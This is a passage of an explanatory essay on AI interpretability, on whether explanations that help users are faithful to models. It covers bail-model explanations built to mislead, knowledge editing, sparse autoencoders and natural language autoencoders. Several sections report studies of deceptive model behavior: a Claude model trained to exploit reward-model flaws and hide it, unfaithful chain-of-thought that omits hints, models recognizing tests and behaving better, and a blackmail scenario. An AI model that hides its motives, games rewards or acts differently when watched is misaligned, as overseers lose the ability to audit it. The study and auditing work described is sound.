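The clerk at Ana's bank predicts refusals well from overdrafts, which the lending model never uses. The general argument behind such cases has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An operational test measures only how having an explanation affects performance on a task.
2. An explanation can improve performance without being true of the model. It may name something that is correlated with the model's output, it may prompt users to apply what they already know, or it may lead to a change in the model that works for a different reason.
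3. So success on the task does not by itself establish that the explanation is faithful.

The gain is one group's performance minus another's, so it does not measure whether an explanation describes the model correctly. Suppose the bank replaces a lending model that checks debts first with one that checks late payments first, and every applicant still gets the same output. Loan officers see the same recommendations and explanations, so the gain stays the same, even though the sentence "the model checks debts first" is now false.

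This is less clear-cut when the task is to predict the model's behavior. People's performance then depends on what the model does, so a good result is some evidence that the explanation fits the model. That evidence is weaker the more easily a false explanation could have produced the same result.

An unfaithful explanation can improve users' decisions by prompting them to apply their own knowledge. For example, a bank's model might score applicants only by their postcode, while its software prints "refused because of debt" under every refusal. An experienced officer who reads this checks the applicant's debts and overrules the model if they are low. The officer's decisions improve because debt predicts default, even though the model ignores it.

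### A biased model with an acceptable explanation

When inputs are correlated, a false explanation can predict a model's outputs perfectly. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with a model that has two inputs. Users want the model to rely on $x_1$ and ignore $x_2$, but it does the reverse and outputs 1 exactly when $x_2 \ge 0$. According to the explanation, the model outputs 1 exactly when $x_1 \ge 0$. If the two inputs are equal for every real person, the explanation predicts every output correctly while naming the wrong input. An artificial case with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$ would expose the error, because the explanation predicts 1 and the model outputs 0.

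They then tested whether such explanations mislead people with relevant training. They asked 47 law students what a model should consider when it predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted it to ignore race and gender, and to use previous jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers used records of about 32,000 defendants to build a model that did the opposite. They made it a readable list of rules so that they could also show students the model itself.

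Their software then produced three explanations, each a different list of rules that imitates the model. Fidelity here is the share of defendants for whom the rules give the same answer as the model. Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
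|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules that use race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules that use none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules that use jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is too large to attribute to chance. It appeared even though the researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

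The study shows that the explanations persuaded students, which is a weaker result than success on a task. No student decided a bail case or predicted what the model would do. If their task was to judge whether the model was fit for use, the explanations that left out race and gender made them worse at it. Those explanations worked only as persuasion, which might matter to a seller of the model.

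The fidelity figures are closer to task success. Someone who applied the most persuasive rules exactly would predict the model's answer for 98.2% of ordinary defendants, but would wrongly believe that the model ignored race. Changing only a defendant's race could reveal the mistake. In a small follow-up, six other students could ask for explanations broken down by race and gender, and only one trusted the model.

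### Edits that work in the wrong place

Researchers often support a claim about where a language model stores a fact by editing that place. But changing one layer could make the model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome even if that layer did not hold the tower's location. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether successful edits show where facts are stored in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers.

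The researchers located facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the prompt with random noise. In one example, noise on the words "The Space Needle" cut a model's probability of completing "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researchers then restored the normal activations a few neighboring layers at a time and recorded how much of the probability returned.

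Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited them with a method called ROME. ROME normally changes layer 6 of this model because earlier tracing had pointed to the early layers on average. For many individual facts, tracing pointed elsewhere, such as to layers 1–3 or 16–20, but the edits still worked. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last.

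Facts with a strong trace at layer 6 were slightly harder to change there, with a correlation of −0.13. They should have been easier to change if tracing showed where to edit. At most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

The scores were so close to the maximum that little variation remained for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving 41.5% unexplained. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points, even when the researchers designed the edit to resemble the tracing procedure.

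They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model has built up in others. Similarly, a programmer could get Ana approved by adding an instruction that fixes her final score at 0.1, and could add it at almost any step of the lending program. Its success at one step would therefore not show that the step contained the reason for her refusal.

Hase and colleagues do not think their results refute causal tracing. They think tracing shows where a model carries information, which is a different question from where to intervene. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives a reason to doubt tracing itself. It traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. That is only one example, but even if tracing is unreliable, an edit that works almost equally well at layers 5 and 21 still cannot show which of them stored the fact.

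Tracing may still be a rough guide to where edits work on average. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared ordinary language models with ones that fill in masked words in any order. In both, tracing pointed to the early-to-middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. Edits worked best in roughly the same region. However, Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying edits directly.

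Checking the chosen location against random ones can also mislead, as Wang and Veitch (2025) show in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. They repeated a study that made a language model more truthful by adjusting 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, components that move information between words. The earlier researchers had picked the heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adjusting these 16 heads in the original way worked far better than adjusting random sets of 16, which often had no noticeable effect.

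That result may be weaker evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness than it appears, because the method used the same activations to pick the heads and to calculate the adjustment, which may have favored the heads it picked. When Wang and Veitch instead trained the best possible adjustment for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the chosen one, and both came close to fine-tuning the whole model. They then tried 24 single heads picked at random, and five matched the fine-tuned model, though none of the five was good at separating true answers from false ones. The original 16 heads kept only a slight advantage, on multiple-choice questions.

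### Features from networks that have learned nothing

Sparse autoencoders are another source of features like those in the Dallas experiment. They rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from many thousands. To interpret a feature, researchers usually have a language model read passages where the feature is active and describe what they have in common. Another language model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in new text, which is an operational test of the description.

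Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. A random network cannot write a sentence, so it has no learned concepts for an autoencoder to find, yet in the largest model the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. The test could still give low scores, since they fell almost to the level of guessing when the researchers fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of every word.

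In the smallest models, random networks scored lower than trained ones. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of a one-layer model in which such scores clearly distinguished trained networks from random ones. The result therefore does not hold for every model, but the gap was narrowest in the larger models.

A likely reason is that a random network still responds consistently to the same word. For instance, an autoencoder can find a feature that is active only on the word "small", and a description that mentions words for size will predict its activity fairly well. That description may be true of the feature, but the experiment undermines the further inference that the network has learned a concept and uses it. Heap and colleagues accept that an autoencoder may be faithfully describing the simple processing in a random network. They also found that features in the later layers of trained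 networks respond to a wider range of words than those in random networks, a difference that the average scores did not show.

Other researchers disputed how much the result matters. According to a comment in the online forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers considered the finding valid but thought the scoring procedure partly explained it. Their view is consistent with the single-word features, which are easy to describe. It also implies a flaw in the score, since a test that gives higher scores to features that are easy to describe is poor evidence of learned concepts.

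In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. These partly randomized autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, which tests whether researchers can use features to change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without disturbing related ones.

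The comparison is less damning than these figures suggest, because the version that came closest on both tests was only partly random. Training could turn its feature directions by up to 37 degrees from their random starting points. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score was only 0.57 to 0.62. The tests can therefore detect some learning, but a high score does not show that the network uses those features.

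Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could count how many an autoencoder found. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, three of the four autoencoder designs found only 7–9% of the features. Yet these three designs reproduced the activations well, accounting for about 71% of the variance. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

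Repeating the interpretability test does not solve the problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that the score for a given autoencoder varied by only about 0.5% between runs. But Chanin could not check whether the score tracked the true features, because artificial features have no meaning that a language model could describe. Chanin could check two other common measures, and under some settings both got worse as the autoencoder trained.

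Removing features is a more informative test. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 from different random starts. Some features appeared in nearly every run and others in almost none. Removing recurring features hurt GPT-2's next-word prediction much more than removing a far larger number of the others. A random network would not give this result, because it cannot predict words to begin with. The test still shows only that the recurring features carry information GPT-2 needs, not that their descriptions are correct.

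### Would repeated success be a coincidence?

These cases leave open a serious objection. A false explanation may succeed once, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if a false explanation kept helping people with many different tasks. Philosophers of science use a similar argument, the no-miracles argument, to defend successful theories. The argument from the two premises does not answer this objection, because it shows only that success does not prove faithfulness. Success could still be strong evidence of faithfulness.

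Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence. Let $F$ mean that the explanation is faithful and $S$ that it succeeds on the test:

$$P(F \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(S \mid F)\,P(F) + P(S \mid \text{not } F)\,P(\text{not } F)}$$

Suppose an auditor at Ana's bank starts with a belief of 0.5 that an explanation is faithful. A faithful explanation would pass the test with a probability of 90%, and an unfaithful one with a probability of 60%. If the explanation passes, the auditor's belief should rise only to

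$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5} = 0.6$$

If an unfaithful explanation had only a 10% chance of passing, the same success would raise the belief to 0.9. The explanation did equally well in both cases, and the resulting beliefs differ only because an unfaithful explanation's chance of passing differs.

Repetition can make up for a weak test. If the tests are independent, each success multiplies the odds by $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$, and after six successes the belief is about 0.92. This is slightly higher than after one success on the strong test, so the objection holds for independent tests.

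But an unfaithful explanation usually succeeds for a reason, and the same reason may help it pass the next test. If overdrafts are correlated with debts among this year's applicants, they probably will be among next year's. In the extreme case, an unfaithful explanation has a 60% chance of resting on a correlation that lets it pass every test, and otherwise it fails them all. If a faithful explanation has a 90% chance of passing every test and otherwise fails them all too, only the first success is evidence that an explanation is faithful.

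| Successes in a row | Belief if the tests are independent | Belief if the same cause decides every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

Real tests fall between the two columns. Varying the tasks helps only if it removes whatever might be making a false explanation work. If high debts and overdrafts always occurred together, the clerk could predict refusals at ten branches, for loans of every size, and learn nothing new about the model. The clerk would learn more from one applicant with high debts and no overdraft.

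How likely an explanation was before the test also matters, especially when researchers have searched through many candidates. Suppose that truthfulness were located in exactly one of the 1,024 attention heads in Wang and Veitch's model, and that editing this head had a 90% chance of matching the fine-tuned model. Going by their sample, about 21% of the other heads, or roughly 213, would pass the same test. If a researcher picked a head at random and it passed, the chance that it was the right one would rise from 0.1% to about 0.4%. The chance stays low because wrong heads far outnumber the right one, even though the right head is more than four times as likely to pass as any given wrong one.

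### Tests that a false explanation would fail

An operational test is good evidence of faithfulness if a faithful explanation would probably pass it and an unfaithful one would probably fail. Researchers can estimate how often unfaithful explanations fail by putting false explanations through the same test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives similar advice. Its title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to social emotions. The paper warns that many interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations of random networks, and calls for testing findings against explicit alternatives.

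Those alternatives have to be strong. A placebo explanation or a random network is easy to set up, and failing to beat one is a bad sign. But beating one rules out little, because the false explanations that matter most are usually much better than random. In the bail study, an explanation taken from a different defendant would probably have predicted the model badly, while the misleading rules predicted it almost perfectly. Wang and Veitch's random heads also looked like weak alternatives until the researchers trained the best adjustment for them.

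A better approach is to look for a case where the explanation and its most plausible competitor predict different results. For the clerk and the bail model, this means changing only debts or race. Kim and colleagues created such a case by retraining the reoffending model without the number of prior crimes. Explanations that relied on common sense then did little better than guessing.

Interventions inside a model can meet the same standard. Replacing "Texas" with "California" in the Dallas experiment did so, because the competing explanation, memorization, would not have predicted "Sacramento". An arbitrary wrong answer would have been much weaker evidence, since many kinds of damage to the model can cause one.

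A test can support only the part of an explanation that affects the test's result. Ana's bank might use altered applications to test the statement "the model checks debts first, and refuses anyone with high debts or a late payment". Successful predictions would be evidence for the rule, but however many there were, they would give the auditor no evidence about the order of the checks, because the order doesn't affect which applications are refused.

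## Explanations in words: model reasoning and translated activations

Some explanations of language models are written in ordinary sentences. Two kinds that auditors use are the chain of thought a model writes before it answers and the output of a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns a model's activations into text. Researchers have run both operational and faithfulness checks on each, and the two types of check often give different results.

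### Written reasoning and the hint test

Language models get more questions right when they write out their steps, but those steps may not show how the model reached its answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* cites experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short or put mistakes into it. The models often gave the same answer as before, so in those cases the answer did not depend on the steps the researchers had changed or removed.

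Researchers use hint tests to find influences on a model's answer that its reasoning leaves out. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model reliably switches to B, the hint caused the switch, because nothing else in the prompt changed. The researchers then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues used this method on chains of thought in 2023. In one version, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on the next question and justified it with reasons that had nothing to do with the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran hint tests on two newer models that write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of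 the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39% of the time.

A model could get a perfect score on such a test by mentioning every hint, whether or not it made a difference. Karvonen and colleagues guard against this by including hints that agree with the answer the model would give without them. They ask the model whether its answer would change without the hint, and "yes" is correct only if the hint had changed it. But researchers plant these hints, and good results on them may not carry over to other causes. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on hints but by only 2 on more general questions.

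Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank object that tests like these measure self-consistency, not faithfulness. A hint test compares what a model writes about its answer with how its answers change. Both are outputs, so the test cannot distinguish two models that differ only in their internal steps, like the two sorting programs.

The objection is right that passing the test shows at most behavioral faithfulness. Failing it is more informative. If adding the hint changed the answer, then the hint was a cause regardless of what happened inside the model, so reasoning that omits it is incomplete.

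METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that a chain of thought can be highly informative even if it is unfaithful by the hint test. Most hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. When METR made it hard to get from the hint to the answer, the models nearly always did the work in writing, so a reader could see that they had used the hint.

METR's argument applies only to thinking that a model cannot do without writing it out, and newer models can do more thinking without writing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November 2026 that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If so,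 written reasoning will probably reveal less as models improve, which is one reason to try to read their activations directly.

### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced NLAs at Anthropic. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes in an activation and writes a description of it, usually four or five short passages. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training repeats four steps:

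1. Run the model under study on some text and save the activation $h$ from one layer at one token.
2. Have the verbalizer write several descriptions of $h$.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description $z$ into an activation $\hat{h}(z)$.
4. Adjust the verbalizer to make descriptions with small errors more likely, and adjust the reconstructor to make the errors smaller.

The error is the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

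$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \hat{h}(z)\|^2\right]$$

Researchers report it as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares it with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \bar{h}\|^2\right]}$$

For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is $1 - 0.15/0.5 = 70\%$. Perfect reconstruction would give 100%. The NLAs that Anthropic built for three Claude models reached 60% to 80%.

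This objective scores a description only by the activation that the reconstructor builds from it, so a false sentence scores as well as a true one if both lead to the same activation.

The objective does not require readable text either. In some early experiments, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE went up. The researchers now first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. During the rest of training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its starting style. The descriptions are fluent because of the summaries and the penalty, so their fluency is not evidence that they are accurate.

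### What the descriptions have helped people find

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers examined five such conversations, each with a different reply language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the model used it and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

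This made the researchers suspect that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

The NLA was useful here, but there was no control, so nobody knows how long the search would have taken without it. In Karvonen and colleagues' test, older Claude models often guessed the causes of four cases, including this one.

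Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used controls in an auditing game whose target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training texts included an invented paper, supposedly from Oxford, about 52 flaws in reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. One flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the target model to exploit 47 of the flaws and hide that it was doing so.

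An AI agent then investigated the model. To win, it had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited flaws in reward models, so noticing the chocolate was not enough. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives the win rates for agents without access to the training data, and the paper describes the other results.

| Training data the agent could search | Without an NLA | With an NLA |
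|---|---|---|
| None | Under 3% of audits won, even with other interpretability tools | 12% to 15% won |
| All of it | Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help | More audits won than without |
| Only the texts from pretraining, including the invented paper | Searching worked well | No benefit |

The gain without training data is the most important result, because in a real audit there may be no incriminating document to find. Still, agents with an NLA failed more than 80% of the time. The result also depended on which layer the NLA read. NLAs that read a later layer mentioned some of the model's particular biases but not reward models.

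It is also unclear where the information behind the NLA's success came from. The researchers did not train the NLA on the invented paper, but they made both of its parts from copies of the target model, which had learned about the paper. The verbalizer might therefore have used information stored in its own weights rather than in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that NLA training brings out what the target model had learned. The source may not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the motive, but it matters to anyone who takes the description as a report of what was in that activation.

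Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used an NLA to find words that models had been trained to conceal. They gave the NLA the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model, and its descriptions revealed the word for most of the models.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested how much a reader can learn from descriptions. They gave the reader, a language model, a description without the text it came from, and asked about the text's topic, tense, sentiment and similar properties. With descriptions from the four NLAs that Anthropic has released for open-weight models, the reader answered 79% to 86% of the questions correctly. It also picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates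 at least 96% of the time.

A control experiment used the description of a very similar text with a different answer, such as "Bob lent Alice a book" in place of "Alice lent Bob a book". The reader gave the correct answer a higher probability with the right description, and this advantage grew during training. The descriptions therefore contain more than the general topic.

These scores measure how much a description helps a reader who has nothing else. Auditors usually have the text as well, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on their own similar tests. Karvonen and colleagues gave their agents the text and found that NLAs did not help the agents predict the effects of prompt edits.

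### Useful descriptions with false details

NLA descriptions often contain made-up details. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyme about a man who grabs a carrot, the NLA's description included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, another description named a chronicle that the text did not mention.

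Another language model compared the descriptions with the original texts. The texts supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about specific details. The false claims were usually still related to the text. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

Lek and colleagues measured usefulness and accuracy on the same released NLAs:

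| Model under study | Questions about the text answered correctly | Claims that the text contradicted or did not support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

One of their examples shows how both columns can be high. The text gives the real name of a singer who performs as Jonn Hart. The description correctly conveys that the text is about someone's real name, so a reader could use it to identify the topic, but it gives several invented names, including "Kristopher Ellis".

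Training can make NLA descriptions more useful while increasing the share of their claims that are false or unsupported. Lek and colleagues found this when they trained NLAs for three open-weight models, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for their Claude NLAs. The two teams used different models and judges, so it is not clear whether the increase is typical.

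All these figures come from comparing descriptions with the text, as a proxy for comparing them with the activation. If a model has misread a name, a description that repeats the wrong name is wrong about the text but accurate about the activation. But misreadings are unlikely to account for most of the errors, because a single description can contain several incompatible names.

Lek and colleagues cite an experiment showing that the reconstruction score depends little on accuracy. The experimenters trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B. They prepared the control with ordinary summaries by Claude, and the other with summaries that they had asked Claude to make entirely false.

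| | Prepared with ordinary summaries | Prepared with false summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after preparation | 61% | 33% |
| FVE after full training | 70% | 68% |
| Claims true of the text after preparation | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the text after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA came to reconstruct activations almost as well as the first, but its descriptions were still about a tenth as accurate. In another run, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. Training removed it completely within 100 steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it could not help the reconstructor tell them apart. False statements that varied with the text could help, and many survived.

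This evidence comes from one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used. The false summaries were also partly true, since Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that may have been a large part of what the reconstructor needed. An NLA prepared with only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the end of the text, reached an FVE of 67%.

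*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested the released NLA for the same model by changing one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and rerunning the reconstructor. Only about 2% of the 1,517 claims noticeably affected the reconstruction when changed. Paraphrasing the whole description did little harm, but hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction, so the score seems to depend on the description's gist.

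The 2% is a lower bound, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Dingeto also tried to read information directly from the activations with simple decoders, which were about three times less accurate for specific facts than for the gist. The activations may not contain many of the details, in which case the verbalizer has to make them up or leave them out.

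### Identifying a state without saying what it does

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, by Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld, argues that false details are a symptom of a more basic problem, which is that reconstruction only requires a description to identify an activation, meaning to pick it out from others. The description does not also have to characterize the activation, meaning to say what it does in the model.

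Suppose a clerk at Ana's bank asks a colleague for the file of "Ana, the woman we refused over an outdated address". The colleague brings the right file, although the bank refused her for a different reason. Someone who judged the request only by whether the right file arrived would miss the mistake.

Šekrst and Geld imagine an NLA that describes an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first description identifies the activation, and the second characterizes it. If the reconstructor needs only the first, deleting the second does not change the score. Replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score only if the new wording moved the reconstructed activation further from the original.

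An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doesn't settle this. When they deleted single claims from descriptions, removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but removing false claims related to the text did more harm than removing unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that this is expected if the score rewards closeness to the right activation, since true claims are usually the closest. The results were noisy. They also don't show how the reconstructor treats claims about what the model is doing, because all the deleted claims were about the text. True claims about what the model is doing may also help reconstruction on average, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

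Lek and colleagues prove a related result, which is that the score can also fail to reward true information. They scale every activation to length 1. Let $\mu(z)$ be the average of all the activations that receive the description $z$. Even a perfect reconstructor then has an expected error of

$$2 - 2\|\mu(z)\|$$

The error depends only on the length of the average. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. With no description, the average is zero and the error is 2. The description "east or west" is true and rules out half the possibilities, but the verbalizer does not lower the error by writing it, because east and west also average to zero.

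Their method, Flow-NLA, rewards such information by giving the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and having it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, "east or west" is now helpful because it rules out north. For Gemma-3-12B, this cut the share of contradicted or unsupported claims from 77.8% to 60.8%, still a majority, while the share of correct answers about the text hardly changed (84.2% and 83.8%). Lek and colleagues add that the new reward does not guarantee mechanistic faithfulness either.

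The two parts of an NLA can also develop a private code. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose contents were known exactly. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer used some false wording that the reconstructor relied on, much as "Tuesday" could stand for "Friday" in a code. Dingeto exposed the codes by switching to a reconstructor that had not been trained on that verbalizer's output. The new reconstructor made far less use of the coded wording but still used the true claims.

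Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in the Claude NLAs, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely reduced the FVE. This is evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but weaker evidence against a code like Dingeto's, because a paraphrase or translation would probably keep the false content.

### Testing a description by changing the model

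The reconstructor can turn an edited description into a new activation, so it can be used to test whether a description is right about what an activation does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the rhyme about the carrot. After the first line, which ends in "grab it", the descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and reconstructed an activation from each version. They then added the difference between the two activations to the model's real activation at the line break.

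About half the time, the change worked and the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright had no effect on this model, but it worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning. Failures may therefore come from using an NLA for the wrong layer rather than from a false description.

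The successes also have a simpler explanation. The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the change may have made "mouse" a more likely output without affecting any plan. To address this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they asked the model for a random odd number but included a line of code in the prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect.

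The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it cannot have worked by promoting a particular answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the NLA had captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld think it shows less, because adding the difference may have worked like adding a sentence to the prompt that says even numbers are penalized. The activation would then influence the choice but might represent an instruction or a tendency towards certain answers rather than a belief. The behavior was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

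The same disagreement arises over tests of whether models can tell they are being evaluated. A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so researchers want to detect that recognition even when the model doesn't write about it. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, descriptions pointed to such awareness in 16% of the transcripts, though the model never wrote about it. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and, according to Anthropic, less than 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

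Nobody can observe what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It was usually higher for evaluations than for real use. It rose when they pushed the model's activations towards "this is a test" and fell when they pushed them the other way. When they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic, it fell or stayed the same.

Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model distinguishes tests from real use. But they argue that it could represent the artificial style of the prompts or the format of a benchmark, and all three checks would have given the same results. This is a fair criticism of the word "awareness", but it matters less if researchers only want to know which of two tests looks more artificial to the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend the measure for such comparisons, and warn against reading 20% as the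 model's own estimate of the chance that it is being tested. In one test, where Claude had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own writing did.

### Hypotheses that are hard to check

The inventors of NLAs read the descriptions for themes and repeated claims, use them to form hypotheses, and try to confirm those hypotheses by other means before relying on them. In the Russian case, they found confirmation in the training data. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a calculator that the researchers had rigged to give a wrong answer. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the right answer, and a graph of its active features supported this.

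Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice is "sound exactly where it is least needed". Researchers can usually check a hypothesis about ordinary behavior by other methods, and might have found the cause without an NLA. They most want NLAs to detect hidden motives, deception and unspoken suspicion of being tested, for which they often have no independent evidence. The auditing game had a known answer only because researchers had planted the motive.

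This is a strong argument against treating a description as proof, but corroboration in the hard cases can be partial. Šekrst and Geld themselves suggest a check based on the rhyme experiment. An auditor edits only the part of the description that says what the activation does. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score gives that part no support. If the reconstruction changes, the auditor applies the difference to the model and checks whether its behavior changes as the description implies.

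A true description might often fail such a check, since the edit to the rhyme worked only about half the time. If a description passes, the auditor knows that the activation influences the behavior, but still has to rule out other accounts of what the activation represents, as with the reward for even numbers.

Šekrst and Geld would require more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. To decide where to look next, they think it may be enough to report how often an NLA's checkable claims are false and to separate the claims that identify an activation from those that characterize it. In a safety audit, they would not record a characterization until it had passed a test that changes the model.

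## Why a faithful explanation may fail in use

Suppose Ana's bank replaces its lending rule with a neural network that has 8 billion weights, and sends her a printout of every weight and operation. The printout is perfectly faithful because it contains the whole computation. In principle, Ana could use it to predict the network's decisions by working through the calculation by hand, then changing her debt ratio and starting again. But just reading the weights, at one per second without a break, would take her about 250 years, so the printout would not help her get a loan.

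*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) uses the same extreme case to describe a trade-off. A full list of a classifier's parameters is complete but impossible to understand, while a simplified account is easier to follow but may mislead.

The printout fails because of Ana's limits, not because anything is missing from it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* proves a general version of this point. Suppose a loan officer has to judge whether an applicant will repay. The officer sees the applicant's data $X$ and the model's prediction $\hat{Y}$, and may also see an explanation $Z$ that software calculates from them. Let $R$ be the best average performance that anyone could achieve with the given information. Then

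$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

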